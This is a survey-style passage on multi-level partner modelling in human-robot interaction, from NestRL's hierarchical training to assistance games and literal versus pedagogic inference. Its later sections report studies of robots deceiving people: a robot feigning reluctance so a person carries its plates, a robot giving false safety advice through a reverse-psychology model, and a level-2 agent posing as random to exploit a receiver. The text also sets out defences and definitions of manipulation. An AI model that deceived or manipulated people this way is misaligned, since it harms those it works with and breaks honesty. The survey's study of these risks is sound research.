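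Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that people adapt only in ways that make sense given what they believe about the robot. One version of this assumption sorts partners into levels. Level-0 partners never adapt, level-1 partners adapt to level-0 partners, and partners at each higher level reason about how those below them adapt.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) shows that a newcomer to a group needs to know more than that its members are sensible learners who cooperate well with each other. The group may depend on an arbitrary convention, such as an opening sequence of moves that works like a handshake, and may treat a newcomer that gets it wrong as an impostor. A newcomer that can first watch the members work together can imitate them for long enough to reach a good arrangement and then keep to it, which takes far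 fewer examples than learning to imitate them completely.

### Training one level at a time

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of a hierarchy into a method for training robots to work with people who adapt. It was tested in a version of Overcooked in which two cooks have 40 time steps to make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and the cooks can't cross to the other side or talk. A round is five attempts with the same partner.

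The researchers wrote the level-0 cooks by hand. Each made only one salad, whatever its partner did. They then trained level-1 cooks with these partners, so a level-1 cook had to work out which salad its partner was making and join in. Finally, they froze the level-1 cooks and trained the level-2 robot with them.

The robot has a neural network that condenses everything it has seen of its partner into a short list of numbers. It uses this list instead of computing a nested belief as in an I-POMDP, so the nesting exists only in the order of training.

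Training two adaptive cooks together would be simpler, but they tend to develop private signals. One cook might step backwards to mean "tomato", which a stranger wouldn't understand. Cooks that Biswas and colleagues trained together succeeded every time with their training partners, but only 18.75 per cent of the time with cooks from other training runs. Even cooks that had settled on the same salad often failed together.

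*NestRL* includes a theorem that training level by level prevents such signals. It defines a signalling convention as a way of cooperating that relies on an arbitrary signal and fails with anyone who uses any other way. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The level-0 partners use no such signals.
- Each learner finds the best possible average result across at least two partners from the level below, and some single policy would cooperate perfectly with all of them.
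- The partners from the level below do not change while the learner trains.

Since one policy could be perfect with every partner, a learner with the best possible average must be perfect with each of them. The level-1 learner cannot rely on a private signal, because it would then fail with level-0 partners, who do not use one. The level-2 learner's partners therefore do not use private signals either, and the same argument applies at every higher level.

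The second assumption is hard to meet, because real training rarely finds the best possible policy, and a robot may have to waste some time before it knows which partner it has. The definition of a signalling convention is also narrow. It doesn't cover habits that confuse only some partners, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will cooperate well with people.

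Biswas and colleagues compared their robot with five existing methods for adapting to a partner. PACE learns to identify which of its training partners it is paired with, while LIAM learns to predict what its partner will see and do. LIAMX is a version of LIAM that keeps a memory of earlier attempts. LILI learns to use the previous attempt to predict what will happen next, and Generalist has a memory but no separate model of its partner. These methods succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with static level-0 partners. The table shows their success rates with level-1 partners that were not used in training.

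| Method | Original training (static partners) | Nested training (adaptive partners) |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |

Nested training improved every method, and three of the existing methods then did better than NestRL's own network, some slightly and some clearly. The gain evidently came more from the training partners than from the network's design. However, the same training procedure produced both the test partners and the partners used in nested training, so these results do not show how the robots would cope with partners who adapt differently.

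The doorway game helps to explain the low scores in the middle column. A robot trained only with level-0 partners is at level 1, so in this test it met partners at its own level. Level-1 cooks learn to wait, and when working with level-0 cooks they committed to a salad after their partner 85.5 per cent of the time. The level-2 robot learned to lead, and committed before its level-1 partner 79.6 per cent of the time. Robots using the existing methods with their original training committed first only 23 to 46 per cent of the time.

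The level-2 robot succeeded about as often when it followed as when it led, which seems to contradict this explanation. But Biswas and colleagues could include only attempts in which someone put an ingredient on the plate, so their comparison leaves out any attempt where both cooks hesitated until time ran out.

In a second game, where two agents had to reach the same piece of fruit and pick it up together, an agent that had learned to lead could also follow. This level-2 agent trained only with level-1 partners, yet it succeeded 94 per cent of the time with level-0 partners and 86 per cent of the time with new level-1 partners. The best existing method tested in that game succeeded 58 per cent of the time with those level-1 partners. In the doorway, by contrast, a level-2 robot usually collides with a level-0 person. The agents in the fruit game could watch each other move for up to 80 steps,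 which gave the level-2 agent time to notice that its partner was not going to follow.

Leading also fails if the partner cannot do what the leader has chosen. In a larger kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two. The level-2 robot learned to pick up an ingredient and watch how its partner reacted before putting anything on the plate. The partner typically responded after 12 steps if it could use the ingredient and after 29 if it could not. The robot succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for the existing methods with their original training.

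An agent using the language model GPT-6.1, with no training in the game, succeeded more often than NestRL in the small kitchen (89 per cent against 82) but much less often in the large one (33 per cent). Its success rate there rose from 16 per cent on the first attempt with a partner to 46 per cent on the fifth, as it slowly learned what the partner could make.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a closely related method that trains its level-2 agent with both level-0 and level-1 partners. This is closer to the cognitive hierarchy, and it prepares the agent both for partners who will follow its lead and for those who won't. The level-1 partners each know only some of the possible conventions, so the agent has to find out which ones they share and steer towards the best. The experiments used fairly small sets of conventions, and it is unclear whether the method would work with many overlapping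 ones.

Biswas and colleagues also tested their robot with 25 people recruited online, who each played two rounds with NestRL and two with PACE. Teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 52.0 per cent for PACE. NestRL's results improved over the five attempts in a round, while PACE's stayed about the same. Participants felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.4 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for PACE).

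These results are consistent with people behaving more like level-1 partners than level-0 ones in this game, but the procedure may have encouraged this. Participants first practised with rule-based partners and read that their partner might prefer different recipes, which could have taught them to watch and follow their partner. They also played with the original PACE agent, which was trained with static partners. A version of PACE with nested training had matched NestRL in simulation, but the researchers did not test that version with people. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of NestRL's advantage came from nested training and how much came from other differences between the two agents.

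## Is it safer to read a person's actions literally or as teaching?

Reasoning to the wrong depth leads to a collision or a standstill in the doorway. When a robot is learning what a person wants, the same mistake can make it infer the wrong goal. Someone who puts tomatoes on the counter may just be starting to cook, or may be showing the robot that dinner is soup. The robot can infer more from the tomatoes if it assumes the person is teaching, but only if that assumption is correct.

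### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this situation as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. Both start out knowing how likely each possible goal is. They see each other's actions and try to earn as much reward as they can.

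The assistants that Fern and colleagues studied also help a person whose goal is hidden from them, but they treat the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person is a player who can change their actions to help the robot learn faster. The designer does not have to reward this teaching separately, because a robot that knows the goal is more useful to the person.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method of inferring goals from behaviour, assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot assumes this, the person can sometimes do better by acting differently. In their example, the person first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

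Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. The best pair for the person to make is two staples, worth 1.02. After seeing this, a robot that started out treating every preference as equally likely would conclude that the person clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own pair and gains 4.1 from the robot's items. A robot that expected the person to teach this way would make the same items, so the whole gain here comes from the person's teaching rather than from deeper reasoning by the robot.

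### Two kinds of person and two kinds of robot

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares four agents. In the table, each agent after the first models the one above it.

| Agent | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | pursues the goal | 0 |
| Literal robot | infers the goal, assuming a literal human | 1 |
| Pedagogic human | also picks actions that show a literal robot the goal | 2 |
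| Pedagogic robot | infers the goal, assuming a pedagogic human | 3 |

Other researchers call the pedagogic robot "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose particular words.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to learn whether the grass is off limits. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is fine too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

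Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot had thought both possibilities equally likely. The literal robot now gives the grass a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

of being fine. The pedagogic robot gives it a probability of zero, because a teacher would have walked on it. If the person is in fact literal, the pedagogic robot has concluded too much. If the person is pedagogic, the literal robot has concluded too little.

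The consequences depend on what the robot does next. Suppose crossing the grass is worth 6 to both of them if it is fine and −10 if it is not, and going round is worth 0. The robot can also ask first, for a reward of −1. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot asks, which is worth 5 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1, and the pedagogic robot goes round. Both robots cross if they saw the person on the grass. If the grass is fine half of the time, the average rewards are:

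| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 3 |

### The case for expecting to be taught

The best result in the table comes when the person teaches and the robot expects to be taught. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, argue that robots should aim for this, since people naturally teach and interpret each other's teaching. Their method looks for an equilibrium in which the person's choice of action and the robot's interpretation of it fit each other, instead of stopping at a fixed level of reasoning. It assumes that the person can work out what the robot currently believes, with some error.

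In one simulation, a person wants soup but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person waits for one turn. A robot that reads this literally fails to work out the goal, but one that reads it as teaching reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and so switches to soup.

With four possible recipes, the pedagogic pair cooked the right one 97 per cent of the time and the literal pair 46 per cent. When the simulated person chose much more erratically, the pedagogic pair's success rate fell to 29 per cent and the literal pair's to 24 per cent. Fisac and colleagues point out that there may be several equilibria. A blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or, if both parties expect it, "fetch the red one". The first is more natural, but both are consistent.

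Solving these games is slow because a planner has to consider every rule the person might follow, where a rule specifies an action for each possible goal. With four actions and four recipes, there are 4^4 = 256 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner that avoids searching through them. Each plan it evaluates already specifies the robot's response to each action the person might take, so the planner can work out directly which action would suit each goal. In a small cooking game with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

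Fisac and colleagues changed the person and the robot together, so their comparison cannot show which change produced the gain. Malik and colleagues also simulated the mixed pairs, in which only one of the two changed. The table shows how often each pair made the correct recipe out of four when the robot expected the person to choose without error.

| Simulated person | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
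|---|---|---|
| Literal, no errors | 70% | 74% |
| Literal, noisy | 38% | 36% |
| Pedagogic, no errors | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 97% | 96% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the person's teaching. The pedagogic robot's small lead in the first row is probably chance, because the literal robot's replies to that person are the best possible. When Malik and colleagues built the robots to expect noisy choices, the literal robot's success rate with people who taught fell to about 75 per cent, while the pedagogic robot still succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

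Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked on a screen with both robots. The pedagogic robot's advantage was marginal overall (p = 0.08) and significant only with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pedagogic robot. The researchers had told participants which robot expected teaching and which would only observe, but many said they behaved the same way with both. One said she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. People may therefore teach a robot whether or not it expects them to, though ten of the 12 had technical backgrounds and each task lasted only two steps.

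### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then:

1. U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human.
2. U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L), because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does.
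3. U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

Together these give U(P, L) ≥ U(L, P). In the grass example, the four payoffs are 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 1.5.

The levels help to explain the asymmetry. In both mismatches, the robot has the wrong model of the person. But a pedagogic human paired with a literal robot has the right model of the robot, while a literal human paired with a pedagogic robot is not considering the robot at all.

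The proof assumes very little about how people teach. They don't have to teach well, as long as their teaching does not make things worse with a literal robot. But it assumes that the robot's model of each kind of person is exactly right, and that the real person is one of the two kinds. It also does not cover people who adapt to a pedagogic robot after using it for a while.

The ranking implies that the literal robot has the better worst case, but a designer may care about the average, so the ranking does not settle which robot to build. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot gains 0.5 over the literal robot when the person is teaching and loses 0.75 when they are not, so it does better on average if more than 60 per cent of people teach.

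The threshold is lower in the block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, where a literal robot that starts with a probability of 0.25 for shape A always builds shape B. The pedagogic robot takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B, so the person can get either shape. Suppose a quarter of people do want A:

- The literal robot builds the right shape 75 per cent of the time with either kind of person.
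- The pedagogic robot always succeeds with people who teach. With literal people it succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time, because half of those who want B put the block at the side.

The ranking still holds, but the pedagogic robot is now better on average if more than a third of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it also has the advantage of giving people more control over the result, even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do.

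Their pedagogic robot relies on a fragile inference, though. For someone who wants B, both placements are equally good for the task, and putting the block on top is better only because a literal robot is then less likely to slip. If the modelled person has a precision of 10 and expects a literal robot with a precision of 1, a block at the side raises the pedagogic robot's probability that the person wants A from 0.25 to about 0.99. If the person expects a robot with a precision of 10, slips are so rare that the two placements are almost equally attractive. The probability then rises only to about 0.32, and the pedagogic robot builds B as well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the person's precision must grow exponentially with the modelled robot's for the signal to stay clear. They tested the method in simulation, without human participants.

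### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected from 60 people for *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Participants steered a character across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules.

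One group earned a bonus for their own points only. The other group knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that this learner's points would add to their own bonus. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once.

Each robot watched a route and guessed which of the eight sets of rules applied. The literal robot assumed that people chose noisily but otherwise tried to earn points. The pedagogic robot assumed that they also valued being informative:

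value of a step = points + κ × (rise in the probability that a literal robot gives to the true rules)

where κ sets how much the person cares about teaching.

The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, as expected from the proof. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate with the people asked to teach, who should have suited the pedagogic robot, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had been more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from the model.

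Some of the people asked to teach may not have been teaching. Only 70.0 per cent of that group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, while 89.7 per cent of the other group fitted the literal model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so this mixture explains only part of the result. People must also have differed from both models in other ways that affected the pedagogic robot more.

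The researchers also tried a model in which each person switches between literal and pedagogic steps. It predicted the teachers' routes far better than either pure model, but using it did not make the pedagogic robot more accurate.

This is good evidence that one well-regarded model of teaching was too fragile to rely on, but it comes from a single simple grid. The teachers thought they were helping a person, and might teach a machine differently. Earlier work had chosen the model's settings to broadly resemble the demonstrations, so another model of teaching might do better. The robots also watched in silence, so teachers could not notice and correct misunderstandings. A learner could instead report what it has understood. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) tested such a system with 101 people.

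### How a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can predict people's actions better and still make the robot worse at inferring their goals. The version here keeps their numbers but is set in a kitchen, where three people want tea and six want coffee.

| | Takes teapot | Fills kettle | Takes coffee grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
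| People who want coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, for coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, for coffee | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both models have the right proportions for tea. Model A also has the right proportions for coffee, and it assigns the nine observed actions four times the probability that Model B does.

The robot has to work backwards from the action to the drink. The teapot and the grinder reveal the drink under either model, so the models differ only on the kettle. If the robot thinks both drinks equally likely beforehand, Model A gives each drink a probability of 1/2 when someone fills the kettle, because under that model a third of each group does so. Model B gives coffee a probability of 2/3. Two of the three people who filled the kettle wanted coffee, so the probability of getting all three drinks right is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 with Model A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148 with Model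 B.

Model B does better here only because the robot also has the wrong starting probabilities. Twice as many people want coffee as tea, and if the robot knew this, it would do better with Model A (0.148 against 0.128). One error makes up for another, as with the simulated car that merged well because its model of the driver was wrong. But the order can also reverse when the starting probabilities are right, if both models are imperfect. For instance, a model might become much better at predicting which cup people use, even though the cup reveals nothing about what they will drink. A designer who wants a robot to infer goals should therefore test how well it infers them, as well as how well it predicts actions.

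### A search system that expects its users to steer it

Software that learns from its users' answers faces the same choice. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) built a system that tries to find a word the user has in mind by showing one word at a time and asking whether it is relevant to the target. The system is a multi-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and must balance trying new ones against returning to those that have worked.

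A simple version takes each answer literally, so "yes" means that this word is relevant. But a user who can guess how the system works may answer with the next question in mind. They might say "yes" to a poor match because it will move the system towards better words. Peltola and colleagues model such a user with

P(answer) ∝ exp(β × expected relevance of the next word after that answer)

where β plays the part of precision. The user in this model plans around a system that takes answers literally, which makes the user level 2 and the system that models them level 3.

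A system that expects this kind of planning learns more from each answer. Suppose there are only two words, with nothing in common, and the first is more relevant. A perfect planner says "yes" to the first so that the system stays with it, or "no" to the second so that the system moves away. Either answer identifies the more relevant word. A system that reads answers literally would have to ask about both words several times.

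Peltola and colleagues simulated users and systems with 100 words and 30 questions. Their results match Milli and Dragan's ranking. Users who planned did better than literal users even when the system took their answers literally, and better still when it expected planning. With a literal user, a system that expected planning did markedly worse than one that took the answers literally.

The researchers then let the system combine both models:

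P(answer) = (1 − α) × P(answer from a literal user) + α × P(answer from a planning user)

The system starts without favoring any value of α, the weight on planning, and estimates it from the user's answers. In simulations, it did about as well as a system that was given the right model from the start. Milli and Dragan's mixture did not help their robot, but their data came from real people, whereas each simulated user here followed one of the two models exactly.

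Ten university students and researchers also tried the system, each with 20 target words. The system with the combined model found relevant words faster than the literal one, and the difference was significant after 12 questions. The study supports allowing for the possibility that users steer, but it did not test a system that always assumed they would. Participants also knew they were supposed to help the system find the word as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to plan.

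Çelikok and colleagues, who describe the same study, note that users must be able to understand a system of this kind, because its model of them depends on their ability to predict what it will do. A user who cannot tell where an answer will lead cannot steer the system, and an update that changes how the system picks its questions could make the planning model wrong until users learn the new pattern.

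## When does a truncated model lead a robot to manipulate people?

A person who knows the goal can choose actions that change what a robot believes, and a robot with private knowledge can do the same to a person. Losey and Sadigh studied this with their trusting human, who learns the robot's objective from its actions and assumes the robot acts as it would if the person already knew that objective. A robot with this model can predict what the person will conclude from each possible action and pick the action whose conclusion suits it best.

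### How the person becomes steerable

The trusting model turns a game for two players into a planning problem for one. The planner tracks the physical situation, the person's objective and the person's belief about the robot's objective. These determine what the modelled person does next, and the robot's actions determine how the belief changes. The planner therefore only has to search through the robot's actions. Losey and Sadigh call the resulting system underactuated, the engineering term for a machine with fewer motors than ways of moving. A crane, for example, has no motor on the load hanging from its cable, but the operator can still place the load by moving the rest of the crane.

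In this calculation, a change in the person's belief matters only because of the action that follows, so the robot will inform the person if the truth leads to the more useful action and mislead them if a falsehood does. A car can also influence a best-responding driver, but it does so by changing the physical situation, so the driver doesn't need to believe anything false.

The model is truncated because the modelled person thinks about the robot's objective but doesn't consider that the robot plans around their beliefs. Losey and Sadigh compare this person with a fully rational human, who knows that the robot does this and interprets its actions accordingly. Predicting the fully rational human requires solving the whole game for an equilibrium, which the trusting model avoids.

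### Four plates

In Losey and Sadigh's main example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, but they cannot both carry in the same round. Both want plates on the table, and each would rather the other brought them:

payoff = plates on the table − θ × (plates carried in round 1)² − θ × (plates carried in round 2)²

The effort weight θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The effort penalty is θ for bringing one plate in a round and 4θ for bringing two. A first plate is therefore worth bringing if θ is below 1, but a second is worth the extra effort only if 3θ is below 1, so θ must be below one third.

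Both weights are below one third, so either the robot or the person would be willing to bring two plates each time. Losey and Sadigh assume that if both know this, the robot does the carrying. It brings all four plates and gets 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, and the person gets 4.

Suppose the person does not know the robot's weight and thinks every value from 0 to 1.5 equally likely. The robot brings one plate. A trusting person reasons that a robot with a weight below 1/3 would have brought two and one with a weight above 1 would have brought none, and concludes that the weight is between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. Since two plates seem too much for the robot, the person brings two in the second round. The robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person gets 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4 by acting as if carrying were harder for it than it is, while the person has lost 2 and the table has one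 plate too few.

Bringing no plates in the first round would falsely suggest an even higher weight, but the table would end up with only two plates, worth 2 to the robot.

A rational human expects this trick and works out which robots would use it. A robot gets 4 − 8θ from carrying everything and 3 − θ from bringing one plate and leaving the rest, so it does better with the trick whenever its weight θ is above 1/7. The human can therefore infer from one plate only that θ is between 1/7 and 1, with a mean of 4/7. That is still above one third, so the rational human also brings two plates and also gets 2. They know the robot may be bluffing, but enough of the robots they might be facing find carrying hard to make two plates the better choice.

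The outcome changes if the person starts out fairly confident that the robot's weight is low. Bringing a single plate no longer persuades a rational human to take over, though it still persuades a trusting one, so the robot brings all four plates when the human is rational.

| Robot's model of the person | Person's initial view of the robot's weight | Robot brings | Person brings | Person's mean estimate of the weight | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
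|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weight | – | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Will believe any weight | – | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | above 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | all values equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 4/7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | all values equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2/3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | probably low | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |
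| Trusting | probably low | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |

Truncation is therefore decisive only in the last two rows. In the middle rows, the person's uncertainty is enough to let the robot exploit them, however well they reason. The second row describes the robot Losey and Sadigh call optimistic, which assumes it can make the person believe anything at no loss to itself. The trusting model is more realistic, since the robot has to behave as if the false belief were true to make the person believe it.

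The robot's reward matters as much as its model. If a designer adds the person's payoff to the robot's with a weight of w, honestly carrying everything is worth 2.4 + 4w to the robot and the trick is worth 2.8 + 2w. When w is above 0.2, carrying everything is worth more, so the robot could still mislead a trusting person but would not gain by it.

### Misleading actions that help, and a test with people

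A person can be misled without ending up worse off. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal for ten seconds. Both aimed to get the table near the goal while saving effort. The simulated person estimated how much weight the robot gave to saving effort, and adjusted that estimate whenever the robot pushed differently than expected.

A robot with the trusting model began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person concluded that the robot had little interest in getting it there and took over. This robot had a lower cost than both the optimistic robot and one that assumed the person knew its weight, at every learning speed the researchers tried. The person's cost was lower too.

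The starting conditions probably help explain why both gained. The person's first estimate of the robot's weight on effort was about 0.1, while the true value averaged 5 and the person's own weight averaged 1. The robot's objective really did penalize effort much more heavily than the person's, so a signal that exaggerated the robot's reluctance also corrected a large underestimate. In the plate game, the same kind of signal moved the person's estimate further from the truth.

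The strategy also depends on the person learning from what they see. Losey and Sadigh simulated people who never revised their estimate, and others who expected the robot to repeat its last push. With these people, the trusting model could do worse than both alternatives, because pulling the table backwards wasted effort without persuading anyone. Losey and Sadigh recommend that a robot unsure of the person should assume they learn quickly, since it will then send fewer of these signals.

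In one study, ten volunteers balanced a simulated pendulum by using the keyboard to move a cart. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. Its designers wanted it to keep the pendulum upright, but also to get people more involved. In five trials the robot always pushed to correct the pendulum, and in another five it started by pushing the wrong way.

Participants put in significantly more effort with the second robot, and the pendulum spent significantly less time upright. They were about equally confident that they understood the two robots (5.45 and 5.05 out of 7), but they agreed much less that the second robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright and shared their objective (3.45, compared with 5.60 for the first). They also reported adapting more to the second robot.

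Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot successfully misled people about its goal. Participants were partly right, though, because the robot did have an objective they did not share. They may also have worked harder because the pendulum was falling over, whatever they believed about the robot. The researchers wrote the rule for the wrong pushes by hand, taking the trusting model as inspiration, instead of having a planner choose them, so the study did not test whether the model predicts how people learn.

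Losey and Sadigh see a use for such behaviour in rehabilitation, where patients may let a robot do too much of the work. The extra effort would benefit a patient, but it is less clear that it would benefit someone left to carry plates.

### False advice from a robot with the same goal

In the plate game the robot misleads the person because their interests differ. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a robot with the wrong kind of human model can deceive a person even when both want the same thing. They simulated a human-robot team searching buildings for threats. The robot scans each building first, then advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The gear takes time to put on, but entering without it is dangerous if there is a threat.

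The modelled person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust in it. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person relies on their own judgement. In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Suppose trust has fallen to 0.2, the robot is certain there is a threat, and the person would wear the gear half the time on their own judgement. The table shows how likely they are to wear it.

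| Robot's advice | Disuse model | Reverse-psychology model |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear (true) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Don't wear it (false) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Under the disuse model, honest advice protects the person better, but under the reverse-psychology model, the robot protects them by lying. When the person then finds the threat, they count the advice as another failure and trust the robot less, which makes them easier to control next time. A trust of 0 would be as useful to this robot as a trust of 1, because the person would be equally predictable. The least useful value is 0.5, where the person is equally likely to wear the gear whichever advice the robot gives.

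Guo and colleagues found that a robot planning with the reverse-psychology model did manipulate trust in this way. They added a bonus for actions that increase trust, starting high and shrinking as the mission went on, which discouraged the manipulation without a large loss in team performance. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a similar problem in a simulated cheating game, where a robot that learned to maximise the team's performance also adopted reverse psychology until the researchers gave it a reason to preserve trust.

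These results come from simulated people, and few real teammates are likely to do the opposite of all advice they distrust. The danger is that a robot misjudges how a person will respond. If the person's trust were actually 0.8, the false advice would leave them unprotected 80 per cent of the time. A shared goal is therefore not enough to keep a robot honest, because the robot also relies on its model of the person to judge what honesty will achieve.

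### Deceiving the level below

Because an interactive POMDP agent cannot represent a partner at its own level or above, a deeper reasoner can plan around its inferences without being recognised. Alon and colleagues define a policy as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The deceiver does at least as well with it as with any other policy.
- For some part of the interaction, the victim finds a false description of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one.
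- The victim acts on this belief in the deceiver's favour, and ends up with less than they expected.

They demonstrate it in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The level-1 receiver knows of only two kinds of level-0 sender. One makes offers at random. The other tries to keep as much as possible but will raise a rejected offer, up to a limit. The receiver can get more from the second kind by rejecting offers, but rejecting a random sender's offer doesn't affect later ones, so the receiver should accept any offer from a random sender.

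A level-2 sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with a generous offer, which a greedy level-0 sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver's Bayesian updating, working as designed, leads it to conclude wrongly that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting because a random sender could make any series of offers. The sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences.

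Alon and colleagues' defence, the aleph-IPOMDP, runs two checks on each candidate. The first tests whether the offers look typical of that kind of sender. One version uses file compression, because a series with many repeated offers compresses more than a random series should. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what that sender would normally have provided. If no candidate passes both checks, the receiver rejects every later offer, so neither player earns anything more.

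The threat works because the level-2 sender can predict it. In simulations, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay more to keep appearing random. In one setting, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent.

No single setting of the defence was best against every sender. With strict settings, the receiver also broke off with senders who really were random, and so earned less than it could have. A deceiver that knows the checks can behave just well enough to pass them. A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a slip or a wrong assumption about the partner, and the basic version of the earnings check also reacts to unexpected generosity.

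A person dealing with a robot that reasons one level deeper is in the receiver's position. People can become suspicious without being able to explain why, and they can walk away, though that is a poor option for a patient who depends on the robot. Alon and colleagues suggest that similar software could monitor a language model's output on a user's behalf, but they tested the defence only on simulated agents in two games.

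### Telling guidance from manipulation

Deeper reasoning can also help the person. In Nakahashi and Yamada's maze study, participants caught the best target about as often with the implicit guidance agent as with the agent that explicitly pointed it out, but felt more in control with implicit guidance. They did much worse with the supportive agent. The implicit guidance agent shared their goal, and the belief it created was true because it was heading for the better target.

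Even so, participants may not have noticed some of this influence. The researchers did not tell them that the agent might guide them. Participants did not find either guidance agent's target significantly easier to identify than the supportive agent's, even though the guidance clearly affected their choices. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people may not have recognised the guidance as a sign of the agent's intentions. People's sense of control is therefore weak evidence that an agent is not steering them. A robot that used the same detours to lead people towards a worse target might get equally good ratings, at least until they saw the result.

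Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort possible definitions of manipulation by four features:

- **Incentive:** the system gains reward in training by changing what people do or think.
- **Intent:** it acts as if it were reasoning or planning about how that change will serve an objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is not aware of how it is trying to change them.
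- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off.

Any planner that uses the trusting model has the first two whenever its reward depends on what the person does. Its actions change the person's belief, which changes the person's action, which affects the reward. A designer can hide this incentive from the robot by having it assume that people ignore what it does, though the robot may still influence them by accident.

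In this account, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is covert. Someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for legal definitions, objects that some manipulation happens in the open, such as a guilt trip, where the target often sees what is going on. Manipulation does not require lying either. Carroll and colleagues point out that you could keep someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes.

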